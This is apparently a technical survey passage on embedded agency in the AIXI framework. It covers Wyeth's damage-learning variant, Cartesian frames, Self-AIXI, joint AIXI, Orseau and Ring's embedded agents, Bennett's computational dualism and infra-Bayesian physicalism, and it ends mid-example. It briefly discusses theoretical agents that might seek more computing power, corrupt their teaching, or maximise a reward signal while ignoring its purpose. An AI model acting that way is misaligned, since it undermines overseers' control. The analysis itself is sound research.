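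AIXI is usually also made to accept its recorded actions and plan as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. You learn from the friend's moves how the game responds to the buttons, but not why the friend pressed them. If an electrode in AIXI's processor makes it act badly, AIXI later treats those actions like the friend's moves. It learns nothing about electrodes, and may well let an anvil destroy it.

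Wyeth's variant ignores the recorded actions. It takes the percepts received so far, works out step by step what AIXI would have chosen, and plans as if those had been the actions. For this to be useful, the percepts must include some view of what the body really did, for example through a camera. Suppose that engineers hold a magnet to the chip of a robot that has chosen to raise its right arm, and the left arm goes up:

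| | Magnet off | Magnet on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI's choice | right | right |
| What the camera shows | right arm rises | left arm rises |
| History in ordinary AIXI | action "right", right arm rises | action "left", left arm rises |
| History in the variant | action "right", right arm rises | action "right", left arm rises |

The arm's movement always matches the recorded action in ordinary AIXI, so there is no mismatch to explain. In the variant, the two differ only near magnets, and hypotheses that predict this mismatch gain weight.

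Wyeth proves a general version of this. Let $f$ be the rule by which damage turns chosen actions into performed ones, let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that applies $f$ to each action on arrival and then behaves like $\mu$. For every sequence of percepts $e_{1:t}$,

$$P(e_{1:t} \mid \text{damaged variant in } \mu) = P(e_{1:t} \mid \text{intact AIXI in } \mu_f).$$

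If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, like any other computable environment. Damage to the agent is then a fact about the environment, which the agent can learn like any other.

The argument from magnets to anvils is informal. The engineers first let the agent learn some physics, then tamper with its hardware without doing lasting harm. The resulting errors follow the physics it already knows, so a rule that predicts them has a short description and gets considerable weight. The same rule predicts that if the chip is crushed, the agent's actions will be useless from then on and it may never receive reward again. The agent therefore avoids anvils, even though none of its hypotheses represents its choices as the chip's output.

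Wyeth thinks that, while the hardware works, the agent is unlikely to learn so much that it concludes physics moves the arm in any case and its choices make no difference. In his words, the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will". Predicting the choices from the physics of the chip is extremely hard, whereas recomputing them gives the right answer every time, so the hypothesis that the choices move the arm predicts better.

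### What the reply needs, and where it fails

The agent needs teachers to begin with. Its forecasts are guaranteed to converge whatever actions are taken, so someone else can steer it past dangers while it learns. Wyeth recommends giving the agent a suitable history as data rather than letting it discover for itself what its actions do. But the guarantee covers only what happens along the path taken. That path can't include an experiment that destroys the agent, so the agent has to extrapolate from the effects of magnets to those of anvils, and whether it does so correctly depends on the prior.

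A bad prior can ruin this. AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that unlucky or adversarial choices cause AIXI "to misbehave drastically". Under such a prior, for instance, the agent might believe that any departure from one fixed routine is disastrous, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the belief. Wyeth considers this reasonable caution given the prior, not a fault in the model. That may be so, but the agent's safety near an anvil then depends on a favourable choice of machine as well as on good lessons.

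Records of other machines are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose AIXI can read the logs of several similar robots, and an anvil destroys one of the robots. AIXI will learn that anvils make other robots' logs stop. Bensinger points out that a person in this position would also think "I am like them", but AIXI has no hypothesis with that content. Wyeth partly agrees, granting that the variant can learn about its embeddedness only through effects on its own performance, and perhaps cannot suspect that it is part of the universe just from observing that computers exist. But the two kinds of evidence should be more useful together. Once the agent has learned from the magnet that its arm depends on a certain chip, it can use other robots' logs to learn what anvils do to such chips.

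Wyeth's theorem also covers only damage to actions. The variant reconstructs its choices from stored percepts, which it takes as given, so it has no protection against damage that alters those percepts. Bensinger raises such a case, in which the agent tampers with its memory and therefore forgets that it did so.

A last difficulty arises because real machines can only approximate AIXI. An approximation that receives more computing power may classify its earlier, worse choices as corrupted. It might then infer that more computing power prevents corruption, and so seek more computing power. Wyeth suspects that this can happen under some approximation schemes but has not managed to prove it.

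### Where to draw the boundary

Ordinary AIXI did not notice the magnet's effect because the history recorded the action after the magnet had altered it. If the engineers had recorded the choice before it reached the damaged part, even the original AIXI would have stored "right" and seen the left arm rise. So what the agent can learn about its own hardware depends on where its designers place the action channel.

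*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a mathematical treatment of different ways to divide the world into agent and environment. A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world in $W$ to each pair. One can write it as a matrix, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the weather is rainy, cloudy or sunny. Transposing the matrix gives another legitimate frame over the same outcomes, in which the weather is the agent and the driver belongs to the environment. The division can also vary with the level of description, since a company can be described as one agent or as a collection of departments.

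The robot and its magnet show how much can depend on the frame. If the agent is only the computation that chooses, the matrix is

| | Magnet off | Magnet on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose right | right arm rises | left arm rises |
| Choose left | left arm rises | left arm rises |

If the agent is everything up to the cable that drives the motors, the magnet belongs to the agent, and the matrix shrinks to

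| | Rest of the world |
| --- | --- |
| Send "right" | right arm rises |
| Send "left" | left arm rises |

Both matrices are correct about which arm rises. In the smaller one, unlike the larger, the agent can guarantee that the right arm will rise. The smaller one cannot represent the fact that a magnet may determine which signal goes out.

This supports the defenders' claim that the split is chosen by whoever models the system and isn't part of the world. It gives less support to the claim that the choice is harmless, since ordinary AIXI gets into trouble with magnets precisely when its designers choose the second matrix. The theory doesn't recommend a boundary, and it contains no probabilities or learning rule. It also retains the split in sense 2, because its basic assumption is that the agent "can freely choose from a set of available actions". The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research,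 describes a frame as a model of agency from the inside that cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws.

Soares also complains that AIXI could not bargain with someone who reads its code. Wyeth responds by moving the boundary between agent and environment. The nearest human equivalent is a patient whose doctor will provide treatment only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. People would do badly at this too, since they can at best direct their attention. A practical approximation of AIXI could do as well as people if an inner core chose which computations the rest of the machine runs and received the results as percepts. The boundary would then fall inside what we would normally call the agent.

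### The modest stance

Some defenders claim only that AIXI is a good model to work with. In July 2026 AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, announced that it would study risks and safeguards using AIXI variants. According to the announcement, Wyeth provisionally takes a "modest stance", on which AIXI can represent the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence and no simpler model can. On this view, the central problem is teaching an agent to act competently on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching. Textbook reinforcement learning cannot represent this problem because it assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's environments include inescapable traps, and its prior gives researchers a way to discuss how an agent generalises about traps it hasn't fallen into.

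A commenter on the announcement objects that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI's framework treats reward as the quantity to maximize, but developers use reward as a signal to elicit the behaviour they want, and an agent that maximizes the signal ignores its purpose. The commenter thinks advanced AI faces something closer to an "assistance game", in which a machine has to work out what a person wants and help bring it about. If this is right, AIXI's framework is too simple, but this has little to do with the agent-environment split, because a fully embedded version with the same rewards would face the same objection.

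*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, March 2026) argues that objections to the split based on embeddedness may matter less for the relatively gradual progress AI has made so far. Large neural networks start out as predictors with opaque inner workings, and developers then train them with rewards, which is close to AIXI's division of labour. Self-improvement has so far looked more like faster software engineering than like a program rewriting itself. This defence depends on how AI develops, and it would weaken if systems began to redesign themselves extensively.

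Wyeth once presented these replies as rebuttals of nearly every criticism of AIXI, but later called that "a drastic overstatement" and said that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. Wyeth finds AIXI's dualism philosophically troubling and thinks a direct implementation would probably need modification. The variant that handles magnets still leaves its own computation outside its hypothesis class (sense 3) and still predicts a single stream of percepts (sense 4). Wyeth also accepts that the original AIXI has nothing to contribute on self-improving agents, and AIXI Labs lists how best to model embedded agents "reasoning about themselves as they improve" as an open question.

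## The case for predicting one's own actions along with percepts

AIXI assigns probabilities to its percepts but not to its actions. Three recent definitions instead include actions in the data the agent predicts. They differ in how closely they connect what the agent learns about itself with what it learns about the world.

### Self-AIXI

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) aimed to save computation rather than to embed the agent. AIXI plans by searching through every possible future, then discards the search after each percept and starts again. Practical systems such as the game-playing program MuZero avoid some of this waste by training a network to predict the moves a search would recommend. Self-AIXI is an idealized agent that relies on such predictions as far as possible.

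Like AIXI, it has a mixture $\xi$ over environments. It also has a mixture $\zeta$ over *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action after each history $h$:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h), \qquad \xi(e \mid h a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h a).$$

The weight $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the agent's current probability that it is running policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu \mid h)$ is its probability that it is in environment $\nu$. Actions update only the weights on policies, and percepts update only the weights on environments.

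For each action $a$, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward if it takes $a$ now and its self-model $\zeta$ picks every later action. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI maximizes only over its present action, whereas AIXI also maximizes over the action at every future step.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for turning right at two junctions in a row, and 0 otherwise. Once AIXI knows the maze, it values the first right turn at 1, because it assumes that it will choose well at the next junction. If Self-AIXI's self-model still gives left and right equal odds, Self-AIXI values the first right turn at only 1/2. Turning left is worth 0, so the agent still turns right, and it does so again at the second junction. The self-model learns from these choices, and if it later predicts a right turn with probability 0.9, the value of the first turn rises to 0.9.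 The agent gradually learns to predict its own improvements, and these predictions replace AIXI's search over future actions.

In experiments with computable approximations, Catt and colleagues found that self-prediction performed better than planning in three environments and equally well in two. They also proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026) dropped some of these assumptions in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

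### Self-prediction with independent beliefs

An agent can predict its own actions without changing what it expects of the world. Wyeth and Hutter show this by writing Self-AIXI's assumptions as one mixture over whole histories:

$$\xi_{\text{dual}}(h) = \sum_{\pi,\,\nu} 2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu^{\pi}(h).$$

Here $\nu^{\pi}$ is the distribution over histories that results when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$. The prior weight of each pair is the product of a policy weight and an environment weight, so the prior treats the two as independent. The double sum therefore splits into a sum over policies times a sum over environments. The sum over policies cancels in the probability of the next percept given the history and the latest action, leaving Hutter's original mixture over environments, up to a constant factor.

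Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, and it plans all the way ahead, it behaves exactly like an agent without a self-model. But the self-model can affect an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, as at the two junctions, because the agent uses it to judge how much the later steps are worth. Meulemans and colleagues still classify Self-AIXI as a decoupled agent, because it learns nothing about its environment from what it learns about itself.

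### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI drops the independence assumption. It applies Solomonoff's mixture $\xi_U$ to the interleaved sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as though nobody had chosen any part of it. The forecast for the next percept is the ordinary conditional probability

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)},$$

and joint AIXI acts so as to maximize expected reward under these forecasts.

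A hypothesis can now be any program that prints actions and percepts, even if no part of the program corresponds to an agent. For example, a program might toss a hidden coin at the start and let the result influence both the actions and the percepts. The mixture still includes every pairing of a lower semicomputable policy with a lower semicomputable environment, and it dominates $\xi_{\text{dual}}$.

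Wyeth and Hutter call this "the most direct way to transform AIXI into an embedded agent".

### Universes and the two-stage update

Meulemans and colleagues call a single distribution over actions and percepts a *universe*, written $\lambda$. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* can start from any countable class of universes and any prior over it, so joint AIXI is a special case. After a history $h$, each universe gives a probability $\lambda(a \mid h)$ to the agent's next action and a probability $\lambda(e \mid ha)$ to the percept that follows. The agent averages these into two forecasts:

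$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h), \qquad \rho(e \mid ha) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid ha)\,\lambda(e \mid ha).$$

The forecast for the action is the self-model, and the forecast for the percept is the environment model. Both use the same weights on universes, which the agent updates twice in each cycle, once for its action and once for the percept:

$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid hae) = w(\lambda \mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid ha)}{\rho(e \mid ha)}.$$

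For example, suppose the agent is a robot that meets another robot from the same factory, and both decide at the same moment whether to wave. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In the friendly universe, the factory builds sociable robots, so the agent waves with probability 0.9 and the other robot with probability 0.8. In the shy universe, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Neither robot sees the other's choice before deciding, so the agent's action doesn't affect the other robot's in either universe.

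The agent waves, and then sees the other robot wave:

| Moment | Weight of friendly universe | Weight of shy universe | Next forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the meeting | 0.5 | 0.5 | The agent will wave: 0.50 |
| The agent has waved | 0.9 | 0.1 | The other robot will wave: 0.74 |
| The other robot has waved | 0.97 | 0.03 | The agent will wave next time: 0.88 |

The forecast of 0.74 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2. If the agent had kept still, its forecast would have been 0.26. An agent that treats its action as an outside intervention learns nothing from its wave, so it leaves both weights at 0.5 and forecasts 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. AIXI and Self-AIXI would both do this. Self-AIXI would treat the wave as evidence, but only about its policy.

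Percepts also update the agent's self-model. After seeing the other robot wave, the agent assigns probability 0.88 to waving itself next time, whereas it would have assigned 0.65 if the other robot had kept still.

This example adapts one by Meulemans and colleagues, who use it to show that splitting each universe into a policy and an environment, then mixing the environments under the old prior, is not enough to reproduce the joint forecast. In general, an action can change the forecast of a percept through its effects within each universe and by giving evidence about which universe this is, but in the robots' case it does so only by giving evidence.

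Wyeth and Hutter describe another option, which they consider arguably more natural than their own definition. It keeps all the joint hypotheses but weights each one only by how well it has predicted percepts, so it would also forecast 0.5 in the example. The resulting mixture dominates both Hutter's original mixture over environments and the percept forecasts of joint AIXI.

Using its own actions as evidence can mislead an agent when its hypotheses misdescribe how it chooses them. Suppose that the agent gets a reward whenever the other robot waves. It will then always wave, since it expects the other robot to wave with probability 0.74 if it waves and 0.26 if it doesn't. But neither universe contains an agent that always waves. Suppose also that the other robot is in fact shy. Over five typical meetings, the agent's five waves each multiply the odds of the friendly universe by nine. The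 other robot waves once, which multiplies the odds by four, and keeps still four times, which divides them by four each time. The odds therefore rise about 900-fold. The agent becomes certain that it lives in the friendly universe, and keeps predicting that the other robot will wave with probability 0.8, when it waves only a fifth of the time. An agent that counted only percepts would have learned that the other robot is shy. Adding a universe in which the agent always waves and the other robot is shy would solve the problem here, because the prior would then have a grain of truth. Whether this can be done for universal mixtures is a separate question.

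The update also requires every action to have a positive probability beforehand. Otherwise the forecast becomes the 0/0 that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Meulemans and colleagues call their version of this condition a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe that generates all actions and percepts at random is enough to meet it.

### Why short descriptions link the agent to its world

The link between the two robots came from an assumption about a factory. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior based on description length creates such links by itself, because agents that share parts have a shorter description together than separately.

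Suppose an agent's decision program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its world contains a second agent that runs the same program, and everything else in that world takes 200 bits. Separate descriptions of the agent and its world take 1,000 and 1,200 bits, or 2,200 in total. A joint description can include the decision program once and specify that it runs in two places, which takes little more than 1,200 bits. The prior weight of this universe is therefore about $2^{1000}$ times what it would be under a prior in which the agent and its world are independent.

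Meulemans and colleagues call the saving the *degree of functional similarity* between policy and environment:

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} \;\approx\; K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda).$$

$w(\pi)$ is the total prior weight of all universes with policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu)$ is the total for environment $\nu$. The approximation is informal, holds up to a constant, and applies to priors based on description length. For the robots, we can use the exact ratio. Each universe has weight 1/2, and each policy and each environment occurs in only one universe, so $S$ is $\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, or one bit. The average of $S$ over all universes, weighted by the prior, is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is zero only if the two are independent.

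The main theorem is that under a Solomonoff prior this mutual information is always positive, for any universal machine and encoding, provided that there are at least two actions and two percepts. Also, for any number of bits, some policy and environment have a greater degree of similarity.

The proof uses a family of policies and environments built around a shared function. Meulemans and colleagues admit that this family is contrived, but they extend the result to other program templates with common subroutines. The extension requires infinitely many universes in which the policy and the environment share the same subroutines, and these subroutines must be identifiable from the behaviour of either one. Otherwise, a shorter program might produce the same behaviour without the shared subroutine, so sharing it would not reduce program length.

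The theorem rules out independence, but it doesn't establish how strong the link is in any particular universe. Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the "similarity" formula measures how far the prior links policies to environments, and that such a link need not reflect similar behaviour. For example, a second robot that always does the opposite of the agent takes only a few more bits to describe than an exact copy, because the program can run the same decision procedure and reverse the answer. The prior therefore makes the agent's actions informative about a second robot, but gives only slightly more weight to the robot copying the agent than to its doing the opposite.

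They also argue that linked beliefs improve prediction. The usual bound on a mixture's total loss is $-\log_2 w(\lambda)$ bits. In either of the robots' universes, this is one bit for the linked mixture and two bits for an agent that holds the same beliefs about policies and environments but treats them as independent. The difference is exactly $S$. These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that two priors with very different values of $S$ can produce identical forecasts. They prove more directly that the linked mixture predicts at least as well on average over universes drawn from its prior. This is a modest result, because the same is true of any Bayesian forecaster and its own prior. In universes where $S$ is negative, the linked mixture may learn more slowly.

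### Why its proponents call this embeddedness

Wyeth and Hutter's reason for applying the term is that the same rules can explain the agent's actions and its percepts.

Meulemans and colleagues start from worlds with several agents. If a rival is trying to guess an agent's next move, the agent needs to predict that guess to predict the rival well, and so it needs some model of itself. They therefore describe predicting actions and percepts together as removing the barrier between the self and the external environment.

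Predicting one's own actions also gives a different picture of choice. Suppose that every universe in the class is deterministic. Taking an action then rules out every universe in which the agent would have done something else. The agent picks the action that leaves it with the most rewarding universes, so it acts "as if" its actions "decide which universe they live in". Meulemans and colleagues compare this with compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a lawful universe. Only one action may be physically possible, but several are open from the agent's standpoint because it doesn't know which universe it is in. On this account, the agent's freedom depends on its ignorance of itself, so it is still a subject with beliefs about a world that includes it.

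Predicting actions most clearly changes sense 2 of the split, that actions are chosen but not predicted. The agent now assigns each action a probability before taking it. But an embedded agent that plans all the way ahead does not use its self-model to plan, and maximizes over actions as AIXI does. The version that looks one step ahead uses the self-model for later actions but still maximizes over the present one. The agent therefore predicts its action and chooses it by separate calculations.

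The choice of action doesn't distinguish an embedded agent from a decoupled one. A decoupled agent would act exactly like the embedded agent at the first meeting if it were certain of a single environment in which waving leads to a wave with probability 0.74 and keeping still leads to one with probability 0.26. Meulemans and colleagues show that one can always construct such a twin, and they call the difference "mainly philosophical" for agents that only maximize expected reward. The difference would matter for agents that deliberately explore to reduce their uncertainty, because the twin has no uncertainty about its environment. The construction is also a little artificial, since the twin's environment comes from the joint mixture and, for joint AIXI, is not lower semicomputable, so it is not among the original AIXI's hypotheses.

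Joint prediction changes the fixed channels of sense 1 less. One machine with one output tape replaces Hutter's two machines, but a fixed code still divides the tape into alternating actions and percepts, and the forecasts depend on that code. The joint format also allows hypotheses in which the program stops just before an action. These hypotheses make the probabilities of the possible next actions sum to less than one, and Meulemans and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist.

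Whether the agent's own computation lies outside its hypothesis class (sense 3) depends on which universes the class contains. Joint AIXI's class excludes that computation, while Meulemans and colleagues design larger classes to include the agent.

All three definitions keep sense 4, the single observer's stream of data. A world may contain many agents, but Meulemans and colleagues reduce it to a "personal" universe for each agent, which assigns probabilities only to that agent's own actions and percepts.

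## The case for making the agent a part of the world's computation

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but none of its hypotheses contains the machinery that chooses them. Some researchers therefore think a shared probability model is not enough. In their view, the world must compute the agent, which means it stores the agent's code, runs it, and can slow it down, alter it or stop it.

### From AIXI to bits on a tape

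Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, reach such an agent in stages. They start from a measure of intelligence by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which scores a policy $\pi$ by its expected total reward in a universal mixture of environments. In this report's notation, with $h$ for the history so far,

$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid ha)\,\big[r + V(\pi, hae)\big].$$

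AIXI is the policy with the highest score. A single choice among whole policies replaces the maximum over each future action in the formula. This doesn't change how AIXI behaves, but it lets us change what a policy is and what runs it.

Orseau and Ring first limit the agent's resources, because AIXI "would compute forever, never taking any action at all". They borrow an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asked which program is best for a given machine. The agent has a fixed number of computing steps per turn and fixed memory for its code and data. If it runs out of time, the machine sends a default action. Each turn the agent outputs an action and the program it will run next, so it can also rewrite itself.

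Next, the code and memory move into the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have. The two may be identical, or people may have added code for a new sensor. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write anything in the agent's memory. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict that someone will update its code. But an environment can also single it out by recognising its code, which cannot happen to AIXI. For any agent, there is an environment that does this and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the full reward, so no agent can do as well as all others in every environment.

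At this stage a device outside the world still runs the code, instantly and without limit. Orseau and Ring finally remove it and let the environment do the running:

| Stage | Where the code is | What runs it | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg's measure and AIXI | outside the world | an outside device | none |
| Bounded, self-modifying agent | outside the world | an outside device | time and memory per turn |
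| Space-embedded agent | in the world, which can rewrite it | an outside device | none |
| Space-time-embedded agent | in the world, which can rewrite it | the world | length of the first program |

The time limit drops out because the world now determines how much computing the agent gets. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ that satisfies

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1:\ \ell(\pi_1) \le L} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

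Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of that content given everything that came before. The function $u$ assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the record so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ discount the future. $L$ is the maximum number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write for the first program. Without this limit, the best first program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later.

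Take the two junctions again, where only two right turns in a row earn a reward of 1. The agent is now a robot whose program has one bit for each junction, 1 for right and 0 for left, and between the junctions radiation flips the second bit with probability 0.1. The four possible programs have these values:

| Initial program | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 |

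AIXI would still value the first right turn at 1, but the embedded formula accounts for the radiation. If the designers may write four bits, and the robot's body follows the majority of the bits for each junction, the designers can store the second turn three times. The robot then succeeds unless at least two of those copies flip, and its value rises to 0.972.

Orseau and Ring suggest two ways to picture such an agent. It can be one tape of a multi-tape Turing machine, with no special interface to the rest. Or it can be a square of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed local rules. In their example, the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders (small moving patterns) may come in from outside and destroy it, so the best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. Once the grid starts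 running, the boundary around the agent may blur or disappear, and $\pi_t$ is then only the part of the world that the utility function evaluates.

### Who picks the program

The $\arg\max$ compares the four programs in the table before the robot exists, and the robot never compares them itself. According to Orseau and Ring, only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, have "genuine choice", and everything the agent later decides is the world's computation on its bits. The beliefs and goals in the formula also belong to the designers. Orseau and Ring suggest treating $\rho$ as a universal mixture adjusted for all we know about the real world, and they note that the agent need not represent $u$ in any way.

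The designer now does the optimizing instead of the agent, and much of AIXI's split from the environment now applies to the designer. The designer acts on the world once, through a fixed channel $L$ bits wide. The formula maximizes over the initial program and conditions on it, as AIXI's formula does with actions, without assigning it a probability. The search for the best program is not represented in $\rho$. The change still helps, because the designer only has to assume that the first $L$ bits arrive intact, while AIXI has to assume that it will keep choosing well for the rest of its life.

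Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately results from the world's initial conditions, much as Solomonoff's data result from a program. They can then ask which worlds would probably have produced a given agent, a question that makes no sense for AIXI because the framework assumes that AIXI exists. But if $\rho$ covers the programmers, it also gives a probability to each initial program, which leaves nothing for the maximization to select. A forecast that the programmers will write 11 gives them no reason to write it. We must either keep the $\arg\max$, along with a chooser outside the model, or drop it and have only a description of a world in which somebody builds robots.

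Wyeth and Hutter raise a different objection. They grant that the final model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it "makes so few assumptions". The Game of Life gives an example that supports them. A square of four live cells never changes unless something disturbs it, so if the heart is such a square and no gliders come, four live cells on an empty grid get the top score. The formula leaves $\rho$ and $u$ open, and whether the best program has to learn, predict or plan depends entirely on them. AIXI's forecasts provably converge because of how Hutter built the mixture, but nothing comparable follows from Orseau and Ring's definition. Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$", and that hiding the interaction inside the world makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Their formula seems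 to me best read as a precise statement of what a designer wants, which is useful even though it gives little help in achieving it.

### Software, hardware and "computational dualism"

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, traces the trouble to the idea of an intelligent program. A program does nothing until hardware runs it, and different hardware might turn the same bits into different behaviour. Bennett writes an agent's performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the interpreter that runs it and $f_3$ the world in which it pursues its goals. Performance therefore depends on $f_2$, so a claim that $f_1$ alone is optimal, as people have made about AIXI, is subjective. Bennett calls this mistake *computational dualism*. The interpreter links software to hardware much as Descartes thought the pineal gland linked mind to body.

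Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is the most intelligent policy by Legg's measure only if AIXI and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. Changing the machine causes difficulty for agents that act, but Bennett grants that a pure predictor loses little, since its number of errors changes only by a constant.

But this argument conflates two kinds of interpreter. The machine in Leike and Hutter's result fixes AIXI's prior, so a different machine gives a different agent. Bennett's hardware is a physical device that executes the code of one given agent. Leike and Hutter's result shows that AIXI's optimality is relative to a prior. It has no bearing on hardware, since no hardware could run AIXI. Bennett's point about hardware is still true, but we can address it by scoring the program and the machine together, as Russell did and as Orseau and Ring's formula does more thoroughly.

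Bennett's alternative changes the order to $f_2(f_3(f_1))$. The laws of nature are the interpreter, the environment is what they run, and the mind is part of the environment. The formal version starts from a set of possible states of the world and counts any set of states as a "declarative program", which is true in those states and false in all others. A finite vocabulary of such programs forms an *abstraction layer*, such as everything that can be true of a particular computer. A task consists of inputs and the correct ways to complete them, and a policy is also a statement in the same vocabulary. Among the policies that fit its examples, a learner should choose the *weakest*, meaning the one compatible with the most statements, whereas AIXI would favour the shortest.

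Suppose a learner's vocabulary has three items: "the light is red", "the light is amber" and "the brake is on". The light can't be red and amber at once. The learner has seen one example, a red light with the brake on. Two policies fit it, "the brake is on" and "the light is red and the brake is on". The first is compatible with three statements (itself alone, with red added, and with amber added), and the second only with itself. The learner picks the first because it is compatible with more statements, so it will also brake at amber. Bennett argues that no other rule makes better use of examples if all tasks are equally likely, and that any other assumption about tasks would attribute preferences to the environment.

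Weakness doesn't depend on how long a policy takes to write down, which removes one kind of arbitrariness, but it does depend on the vocabulary. If neither of two policies implies the other, adding vocabulary items that are compatible with only one of them can reverse their ranking. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence deals with this by choosing the best vocabulary as well, but Bennett says that no system with a finite vocabulary can reach the bound. Treating all tasks as equally likely is also a prior, and Bennett calls the choice of which outputs count as correct "arbitrary". Somebody outside the formalism still supplies the vocabulary, the prior and the correct outputs. Bennett also concludes that artificial general intelligence "will be safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, but this doesn't follow, because a machine could fall far short of the bound and still be dangerous.

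*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) uses computation for the opposite purpose. It proposes treating digital, analog and quantum processes alike as computation, with the same power in principle, which is supposed to remove the distinction between brain and body. The disagreement is partly about what the word "computation" covers. Bennett's complaint applies if only software computes, but much less if the body's mechanics compute too.

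### Which computations does a world run?

Orseau and Ring mark out a tape for the agent by hand, and Bennett picks a vocabulary by hand. In their theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead try to work out from a description of the world which computations the world carries out, and so whether it runs the agent.

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, object that a Cartesian prior favours the observer. For example, one hypothesis is that the laws of physics will change when every pixel of the agent's camera turns black. If pixels are the data, this takes only a few more bits to state than ordinary physics does, so AIXI gives it appreciable weight. The hypothesis becomes very long when stated in terms of particles and fields, because it must also describe the camera. A defender of AIXI can reply that covering the lens once would refute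 the hypothesis, with only a few bits of surprise. Kosoy and Appel answer that rare errors can matter a great deal, and that the difficulty of learning to act can grow much faster than the length of a hypothesis. For example, the number of attempts an agent needs to guess an $n$-digit password is exponential in $n$.

A hypothesis in the theory is a joint belief about computations and physics. The set $\Gamma$ contains every conceivable list of the outputs of all the programs under consideration. In one such list 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. The set $\Phi$ contains the possible physical states, which may be states of atoms in one hypothesis and of quantum fields in another.

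A single probability distribution over these pairs is not enough. If the agent is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, it cannot sensibly ask whether anything in the world depends on the answer, and every program would count as running. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent a belief by a set of distributions, none of which is more likely than another. Ogren (2025) explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that an agent with such beliefs chooses the actions whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest.

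The *bridge transform* takes a hypothesis $\Theta$ and adds a third item to each pair of a list $y$ and a physical state $x$. This is a set $\alpha$ of lists that the physical world cannot tell apart from $y$. If all the lists in $\alpha$ agree about a program's output, the world runs that program. If they disagree about 7 × 9, then in Ogren's example nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 things in seven rows of nine. A distribution over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ belongs to the transform if $y$ is always in $\alpha$ and if it passes a test for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$:

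1. Replace each $y$ with $s(y)$.
2. Discard the cases in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$.
3. Ignore $\alpha$, and check that the remaining distribution over lists and physical states is one that $\Theta$ allows.

In other words, we may change the mathematical facts in any way that physics doesn't register, and the hypothesis must still allow the result.

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp whose behaviour may depend on it:

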